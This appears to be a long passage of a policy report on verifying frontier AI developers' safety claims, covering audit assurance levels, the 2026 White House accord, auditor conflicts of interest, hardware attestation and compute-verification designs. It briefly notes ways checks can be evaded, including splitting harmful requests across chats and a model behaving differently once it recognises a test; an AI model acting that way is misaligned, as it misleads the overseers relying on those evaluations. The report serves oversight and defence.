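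The United States has tried to copy the model for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021, brought together officials and private experts to study major intrusions. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese group's theft of American officials' emails, and criticised the company's security culture. But the board had no power to demand documents, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The administration could end the board's work without Congress's approval because Congress had never established the board in law.

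## Independent audits of developers

Auditors examine a company routinely, whereas investigators arrive after something has gone wrong. Auditors also look at how the company is run, as well as at its models. For example, an auditor who read OpenAI's alert log and interviewed its staff could have found the advice in June 2026 to let a test continue after a security alert, but testing the models would not have revealed that advice.

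The most detailed plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. It defines auditing as using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI or might do so, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They have an interest in a larger market for audits, though they are frank about what auditors would miss.

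### Why a good test result can mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because a correct finding about one part of it can give a false picture of the rest. They describe several ways this happens. A company's famous chatbot may be tightly controlled while an internal version of the same model has far broader permissions. The company may add a tool or loosen a filter after the test, so the result no longer applies to the product. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but do the same work when it is split into harmless-looking pieces across several chats. The company may also protect its model weights poorly even though the product itself is well guarded.

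An audit of a developer would cover its models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how. Hardware records can help reveal a secret training run because it would use a lot of computing power, which the developer would have to explain. Interviews are useful because the safety team may know that it can't stop a release in practice, even if written policy gives it that authority.

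The paper names four kinds of risk for auditors to examine: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The researchers compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every case that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. The list leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. Much of the audit plan applies only to closed models.

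Different parts of a company need checking at different intervals. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year and examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, while software continuously monitors for changes to filters and settings. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it.

### Four levels of assurance

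Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Resistance to deception | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; some documents and key staff | Very low; auditors mostly take the company's word | $300,000–$600,000 |
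| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access; any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Can expose most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
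| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Designed for a company that is actively trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates. In January 2026, the researchers thought AAL-1 was possible immediately and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

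An AAL describes how much the auditor knows, not how safe the developer is, so an AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because the best outside reviews had already reached it. Existing reviewers could probably cover most developers at the lower levels. But AAL-1 is a low minimum. The researchers acknowledge that some professions would not call it an audit, and it provides little information about the company beyond the one system examined.

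The researchers propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models, whose risks are the least understood. As an example of a cut-off, they suggest companies that produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. The main gain is that AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions on evidence they have gathered themselves. Auditors can't yet deliver AAL-3, and the researchers warn that impossible demands encourage corner-cutting. Cost is unlikely to hold AAL-2 back, since a million dollars is very little to a company that spends billions on computing. Finding enough auditors and persuading companies to open their records will be harder.

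### One claim, examined four times

Suppose a developer announces in October that "our biological-misuse filter ran on all traffic last quarter". The filter is a program that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor first has to find out what "all traffic" means, including whether it covers requests from the company's own staff, from customers who reach the model through another firm's cloud, or from approved biologists who are exempt from the filter. In this example, the company confirms that it means every request from outside the company between July 1 and September 30.

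At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks reading a description of the filter, interviewing the person in charge of it and sending test requests to several versions of the product. This could expose a missing filter or a policy document that contradicts the claim. But the tests take place in October, and the claim covers the previous three months, for which the auditor has little more than the company's written statement. A fair conclusion would be "we found nothing that contradicts the claim".

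At AAL-2, the auditor can check the quarter itself using logs the company provides. The auditor picks 3,000 requests at random and checks that the filter recorded a result for each one. If it did, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the filter missed no more than about 0.1% of the logged requests. That still allows a serious gap, because 0.1% of a quarter is about two hours, and a busy service can answer millions of requests in that time. So the auditor also reads the incident records and asks engineers whether the filter ever crashed or anyone switched it off to speed up the service.

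The AAL-2 auditor could then conclude that the filter ran on at least 99.9% of the logged traffic and that the records examined showed no outage. But if a large customer used a separate system that never wrote to the logs, no sample of them would reveal the missing traffic.

An AAL-3 auditor would have been monitoring the service since before July and could search the company for such a system. The auditor could also compare the logs with the computing power the company used. If its machines did enough work for 100 billion requests and the logs contain only 90 billion, the company has to explain the difference. The auditor could conclude that the filter ran on all traffic, apart from any listed outages, and that no large service was hidden. The auditor might still fail to detect employees who had tampered with the monitoring software.

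At AAL-4, the auditors would assume that the company might try to deceive them. Each server would produce a signed record of the software it was running, and any later change to that record would leave a trace. Separate teams would check the records, inspect data centres without warning and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden machines. No auditor can do all this yet, but the conclusions of such an audit could hold up even if senior managers had tried to deceive the auditors.

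All four auditors check only whether the filter ran, and a filter that never blocked anything could also run on all traffic. Someone has to attack the filter to find out whether it works, which even an AAL-1 team can do in a few weeks.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the promise most likely to create demand for audits. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of any kind.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which SpaceX owns. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list.

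The accord is two pages long, including the signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This includes hacking, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not break into other systems.
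2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An outside check.** An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

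The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The text creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the White House published them on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

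| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

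These promises have dates, which makes them easier to check than the accord. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The promises also don't specify what the public will see. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company could keep the report and the auditor's name secret.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because an auditor hired by December 31 may have no minimum standards to audit against until a month later. Each company will have its own standards, so a developer that writes loose ones could pass its audit while one that writes strict ones fails.

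*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of an evaluator checking controls it helped design. Another evaluator might agree to examine so little that customers mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules on who may do them, but her criticism is sound because the reported terms contain none of these definitions. The accounting firm EY, which also sells assurance services, advises company boards on the accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

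Anthropic cited the accord in October when it named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Accenture's work as testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment, which is closer to evaluation than to an audit. The accord allows this because it accepts an "auditor or evaluator", but the December promise mentions only an auditor. Evaluators placed inside the company could go further and verify that it keeps its safety commitments, but Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

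### Internal audit

The accord's internal team would do some of the work of an internal audit department, which examines how well a company manages its risks and follows its own rules. Governance Authority's *Internal Audit Function* explains that the department works for the company but typically reports to those who oversee it, such as the board. That way, an auditor who finds a fault in the product division does not have to report it to that division's head.

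Internal auditors know the company's systems and work there all year. In the biological-misuse filter example, they could check every month that each server sends requests through the filter, and record the results. By October the outside auditor would have records made during each month of the quarter. The auditor might repeat one monthly check, compare the results and interview the people who did the work. If everything matched, the auditor could spend more time on the riskiest parts of the claim, such as systems that might bypass the filter.

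Financial auditors already work this way under AS 2605, an American auditing standard. The external auditor stays independent of the company but considers the internal auditors' work when planning the audit, as Governance Authority's *Internal Audit Independence* describes. The external auditor must also judge how competent and objective the internal auditors are, and remains responsible for the final opinion. An internal team whose bonuses depend on launching models on time would deserve less trust than one that answers to independent directors. The December promise does not specify whom the new teams will answer to.

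Brundage and colleagues think internal audits alone can't give outsiders credible assurance, because the auditors are too close to the company. Their strongest warning is Boeing, where America's aviation regulator let employees certify much of the company's work on the regulator's behalf. Boeing eventually certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

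Even so, a good internal audit is better than none, and most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit.

### When the company pays its auditor

An external auditor that depends on the company for its fee and access can face pressure similar to that on outside testers. Even if a contract guarantees the fee whatever the auditor finds, the company can still choose not to hire the auditor again the next year.

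The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, and it sometimes audited work it had helped design. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act later barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor.

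Audit failures continued after the reforms. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly in bank accounts in Asia, probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade, and for several years had relied on documents from Wirecard and an outside trustee without getting confirmation directly from the bank. An auditor of an AI developer makes the same mistake by accepting the company's summary of its logs without looking at the logs.

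In financial accounting, the public tends to assume that audited accounts contain no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts have no major errors. Brundage and colleagues want every AI audit report to state its assurance level, its exclusions and the auditor's reservations, which should help readers avoid a similar misunderstanding. A headline that a company "passed its audit" could easily leave out these details.

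Anthropic's work with Accenture raises questions like those about Andersen. In December 2025 the companies announced a joint business group, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. So Accenture helps clients adopt the models its evaluators will now judge, and a damaging report could hurt its sales. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping its evaluators separate from its sales staff, but outsiders would need to know how it does so.

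Nonprofit auditors have conflicts of interest too. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluation groups are too closely tied to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi he joined after the investigation ended, and it has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Some ties like these are hard to avoid in such a small field, which makes disclosing them more important.

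Auditors who work inside a company may also come to like the people they are supposed to judge. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that auditors will go for drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. An auditor could interview employees at length without sharing an office with them all year, but would then find it harder to notice what nobody mentions.

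### Protecting an auditor's judgement

The easiest remedies apply to individual auditors. Brundage and colleagues say lead auditors should own no shares in a company they audit, and people who move between developers and audit firms should have a cooling-off period. Many of the best-qualified people have recently worked for a developer, so the researchers would let them help with narrow technical questions while someone else leads. A public register could list every auditor's financial interests and former employers.

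Limits on the share of revenue an auditor gets from one client are harder to apply. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An audit firm that earned all its money equally from the six companies in the accord would get about 17% from each, which exceeds both limits. The researchers suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit. Auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI.

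Rotation stops auditors from growing too comfortable with a client. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and the European Union normally requires the company to change its audit firm after ten years. But a new team needs months to understand a frontier developer, and few groups could replace the old one. Changing the lead auditor while keeping some of the technical staff would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole team.

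A pooled fund like the one suggested for outside testers would deal with the conflict more directly. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a similar idea in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Others had auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and a separate team repeated some of the pollution measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less.

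The experiment changed several things at once, so changing the source of payment may not account for all of the improvement. Measuring smoke again is also easier than repeating a judgement about an AI company's safety culture. Still, the result is a good reason to try pooled payment. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards an alternative payment model by the end of 2026, but did not choose one. The accord doesn't mention who should pay.

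Under the researchers' proposal, accreditation would establish who is qualified to audit. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and additional certificates would cover specialities such as biosecurity or information security. Someone without a certificate could still assist with part of an audit. Accredited auditors could lose their status for poor work, which would give them a reason to resist a client who wanted a lenient report.

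Somebody also has to review the auditors' work. In American finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this by inspecting a selection of audits. In about 46% of those it inspected in 2023, auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The board selects many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspections did not prevent these failures, but without them the public would not know about the failures. An equivalent body for AI could have a second auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access and check whether the conclusions match.

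*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed it in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The new body could also inspect auditors, though that is a different task from testing models. It would need board members from outside the industry, because otherwise developers would be supervising their own auditors.

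### The audits done so far

Outside groups have already reviewed some of the developers' safety claims using non-public evidence. These are among the most substantial reviews:

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, 2025 | Anthropic's methods, test results, and information about how it used and safeguarded Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | One kind of risk, in two models |
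| Outside experts on OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | Early drafts of a risk assessment for an open-weight model | Mainly what happens if someone trains the model to be more dangerous |
| METR on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Internal models and evidence about how the companies control AI agents | One subject; the companies decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose |
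| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | Interviews and data on computing power, staff and AI use | One subject; Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic in 2026 went deeper. Its length and the kind of evidence were closer to AAL-2, but METR was trying to answer only one question about the company's research. None of these four reviews was meant to establish whether a developer had followed its whole safety framework. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues also knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

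Developers can also be audited for SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, which cover security, and for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. Anthropic received ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. This certification shows that a company has a system for identifying and handling risks, but the standard does not set a maximum level of risk for a model. Desai describes a newer scheme that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These tests could be useful to customers, but they would not show how a frontier developer handles an unreleased model.

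Nobody can count the qualified auditors exactly, because the field has no agreed qualification. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that safety evaluation groups and government institutes had a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had about 15 to 20, and UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Many of these employees run tests or do research and have never audited a company.

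METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people audits would need. It took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, to cover one subject at one company. If a full audit covered twenty subjects of that size, auditing the six companies in the accord would take around 60 or 70 people working for a year. That is a large share of a few hundred people who already have other work, but it does not look impossible. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 would take many more.

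The total also doesn't show shortages of particular skills. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't examine work that none of them understands. Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. They could start with the technical parts of an audit and learn the rest from experienced colleagues, but they would not be ready to lead one by December 31.

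## Technical proof of what is running

An auditor who reads a developer's test report and questions everyone who worked on it may still not know whether the model customers use today is the one that was tested. None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied gives outsiders a way to check.

A company sometimes doesn't know that its own service has changed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Customers who buy access to an open-weight model from a company other than its developer face the same uncertainty. On a rough measure of tool use, some sellers' versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time.

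### From the test report to the live service

Suppose testers finish testing a model in May and a hospital starts using it in October. The hospital wants to know that it is getting the same model the testers described in their report.

In May the testers use a standard formula to compute a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the file containing the model weights. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, so the report can print the hash without revealing the model. This step assumes that the testers hashed the file they tested.

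The hash also changes when the developer compresses the model, as many do to make it cheaper to run. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that secure hardware compress the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. The statement would show which model the compressed version came from, but not that it is equally safe.

A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) therefore assigns a separate hash to each part of a service, including the standing instructions, the tools and the software that processes the answers. Removing a safety filter would not change the weights' hash, so the May report needs a hash for the filter too.

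In October the hospital can't rely on a hash reported by the server, because a dishonest operator could make it send the May hash while running another model. The hospital needs an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what is running. Some processors and AI chips can run software in a trusted execution environment, an area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering its memory. The processor hashes the software that starts there and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the hardware.

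*Attestable Audit* (2026) extends this method to secret weights. The program that runs the model hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed statement. The hospital can trust the hash because anyone can read the open-source program that computed it. The hospital also sends a random number that the new statement must contain, which stops the server from reusing an old statement. These checks assume that the chip's manufacturer is honest, that nobody has broken the chip and that somebody competent has read the program.

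A developer might still show the hospital one "May hash" and a regulator another. To prevent this, the developer enters the hash in a tamper-evident log, a public record in which later entries depend mathematically on earlier ones, so anyone with an older copy can detect a change. Web browsers already use such logs to help expose fraudulent website certificates. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency log its approved model and instructions when it adopts a policy, so that it can't later change its account of what it approved. A log doesn't prove that its entries are true, and it works only if several outsiders keep copies and compare them.

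Finally, the hospital's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, the program's hash against the published code, and the weights' hash against the log. If everything matches, it sends the patient's question. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the question, the model and the model's test score, which the hospital could later show to a regulator. These checks help only if the hospital's own software works and somebody acts on a mismatch.

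### What a match proves

If all those assumptions hold, a match shows that the answer came from a machine that had loaded the tested weights, which links the test report to the product.

A match between the running model and the tested one doesn't show that the test was good. A model that passed ten easy questions would get an equally valid attestation. The model can also behave differently in use if it recognised the test. A match also doesn't rule out other copies. The developer could run the same model without filters on a machine without attestation, and a hospital connected to an attested machine wouldn't detect this because it can check only that machine.

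The same hardware can help the testers in May. The developer sends encrypted weights into the sealed area, the testers send encrypted questions, and only the score comes out. This prevents the developer from training on the questions and the testers from copying the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), reports that UK AISI has tried confidential safety evaluations of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

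### Working prototypes and their costs

The prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built in 2025 covered the whole chain, but it was slow because its secure hardware had no AI chips. Running a small Llama model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the sealed area and $0.12 on an AI chip. That makes the secure version about 48 times as expensive as the AI chip. (The paper's summary says 21.7 times, but its own cost table gives that ratio for the processors without the sealed area.)

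Secure AI chips have removed most of this overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests to tests and chat sessions on an Nvidia H100. With a Llama model of similar size, a standard knowledge test took 7.9 minutes with attestation and 7.7 without, when the questions fitted in protected memory. A chat session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227. But a single question took 43 seconds instead of 15, because the system had to hash the whole model first. The chip's secure mode was on in both cases, so these figures exclude any slowdown it causes.

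Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from secure mode on a machine with eight newer B200 chips. It was about 1–3% for answering requests and 10–13% for training. Poorly configured software raised the slowdown for answering requests to 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they assumed the chips were secure. They didn't measure how much attestation itself slows the system, but *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its attestation layer did not slow down a model already running in secure mode.

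The overhead is now a few percent, so it is no longer a strong objection to attesting a commercial service. It is harder to answer the objection that the chips themselves may not be secure.

### How far to trust the chips

Baker and colleagues call the record of secure hardware "mixed at best". Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure hardware technologies. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 chip, which many data centres still use, leaves its memory and its links to other H100s unprotected. Nvidia's next generation encrypts both. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims, but a developer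 that runs its own data centre has physical access to every machine in it.

Manufacturers can fix some flaws by updating the built-in software. An attestation can include the software version, so the hospital could refuse machines that lack the fix. Flaws in the chip itself usually last as long as the chip. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several makers' hardware, so readers can choose which attestation to trust. But this gives a thief more chances, since breaking any one system would be enough to leak the weights and the test questions.

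Chips with imperfect security may still be good enough for a hospital checking a commercial supplier. To cheat, a developer would have to break that security secretly and rely on its staff to keep quiet, which is much harder than misstating a model's version in a document.

A checker can also verify which model is running without secure chips, by running the model again and comparing the outputs. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. A checker who has the same model and seed can therefore predict nearly every token. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a full model from a heavily compressed one almost perfectly. The method cost the provider nothing extra. But the checker needs the model's weights, and small differences between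 types of chip can hide small changes to the model's settings.

That makes the method most useful for open-weight models. For models with secret weights, *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider publish a hash of the model, keep about a kilobyte of records per token, and answer random audits with cryptographic evidence.

### A design for rivals

If the United States and China agreed to limit some uses of AI, neither would trust chips that the other had designed or could have tampered with. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published a design for this situation in 2026. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calls it a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. It would work like this:

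1. Network taps, simple devices on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside, hash all the data that passes. Only the hashes leave the data centre. The operator keeps the data and a record of what it was.
2. Later, the other country picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
3. The operator feeds that data into an auditing environment, a small group of computers inside the data centre with no connection to the outside. It contains at least three separate systems: one that the operator trusts, one that the other country trusts and one that a third party trusts.
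4. Each system checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and looks for violations, such as an unapproved model or a forbidden use.
5. If the systems agree, a very short result comes out through a cable that both sides can watch.

Both sides need to trust only simple parts without chips, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light, and inspectors can examine these under a microscope. An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, or the systems' results don't match, the two countries investigate.

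The number of random checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. Under the rule of three, if 3,000 random checks find no problems, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of requests have one, whether the total was a million requests or a billion. A country cheating in secret must also escape detection every time, so even a modest chance of being caught may deter it.

Repeated computations need to match exactly, or a cheater could blame a mismatch on rounding. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that these rounding differences are usually predictable. Several types of Nvidia chip ran a small model, and software on an ordinary processor reproduced every bit of their calculations. The operator only has to record its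 hardware and software setup and, for each step, how many requests the chip was handling together. The method fails for some compressed models because their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

An expert told Baker and colleagues that this kind of imitation could take about 10,000 times as much computing as the original work. Even then, checking one request in a million would add only about 1% to the total computing.

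Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the auditing environment unnecessary. Such a proof shows mathematically that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing the secret data. One proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, took 803 seconds on one AI chip. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, that would rule out violations in more than 0.028% of requests. But the hypothetical fleet answers 17 billion requests a day, so nearly five million of them could still break the rules. Checking a sample of requests is therefore a good way to catch large-scale cheating, but it is likely to miss a few dangerous requests.

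### What MIRI's design still lacks

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets, because nobody has built the whole system. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates, from three weeks of research, that the enclosures, sensors, jammers and other parts needed to stop servers from sending data past the taps would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster.

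Network taps already exist in stock exchanges and telephone networks, but engineers haven't yet built or tried to break the version in which rivals check each other's devices. No one has made a chip with fixed circuits that removes hidden messages from network traffic. Researchers don't know how much of a data centre's ordinary traffic they could reproduce exactly.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much of a data centre's output the declared work can't explain, which would limit how much output from hidden work could leave. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which slower links between chips affected training models differently from using them. The engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that limits those links. Such limits might make it hard for a rival country to train new AI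 models while still allowing it to use them.

The largest gap is that taps can't detect an undeclared data centre. A reader raises this objection in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a discussion of the design on the forum LessWrong. Cankaya agrees that the problem is very important but leaves it out of scope, arguing that the solutions are more political than technical.

### RAND's six layers

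Baker and colleagues do include hidden data centres. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they ask how countries could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. A country would have to show that it had described its declared work truthfully, that this work followed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else and that it had no hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent layers of checks:

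| Layer | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | False claims about how someone made a model or an answer | Flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the declared work needs | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
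| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden data centres | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three technical layers would need extra measures against hidden data centres, such as tracking chips from manufacture to destruction. The layers also protect each other. For example, a government would need engineers to tamper with its chips, and one of them might talk. Large teams make a leak more likely, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, but this safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

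The whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they don't say how long that would take. In 2025, most of the specific problems they list were receiving little or no work. They knew of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices and expected another $2–10 million for related work.

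### Protecting secrets and handling false alarms

Companies may resist any system that puts their weights and customers' data within reach of a rival's equipment. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would exempt small users of AI and require several parties to approve any penalty. The main technical protection is to let very little information out. A precedent is CIVET, a nuclear inspection system that analyses radiation from a warhead behind a barrier and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

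This problem is harder for AI because the auditing environment has to run complicated software on the operator's most valuable data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. A hostile device might signal one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

The parties would also need to agree on what to do about a mismatch, which could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The agreement would soon collapse if every mismatch counted as cheating, but a party could cheat safely if all of them were excused as faults. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then carrying out a focused investigation, then making more intrusive checks and, if doubts remain, temporarily shutting down the chips concerned.

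## What makes a standard binding

Secure hardware can reveal that a developer is running a different model from the one testers examined, but the developer can ignore that finding if it loses nothing by doing so. A developer may have a lot to lose by breaking a voluntary standard that customers insist on, and little to lose by breaking a law if nobody checks or the fine is small.

### What a failed check costs

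Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue releases a model without running the biology tests it promised in its safety framework, and an auditor finds out.

California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the state's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation. This company earns that much in about 13 minutes. In the European Union, a fine for breaking the AI Act could reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion. In both places, officials first have to learn about the missing tests. California doesn't require an audit, so its officials would probably depend on an employee or a journalist to report them.

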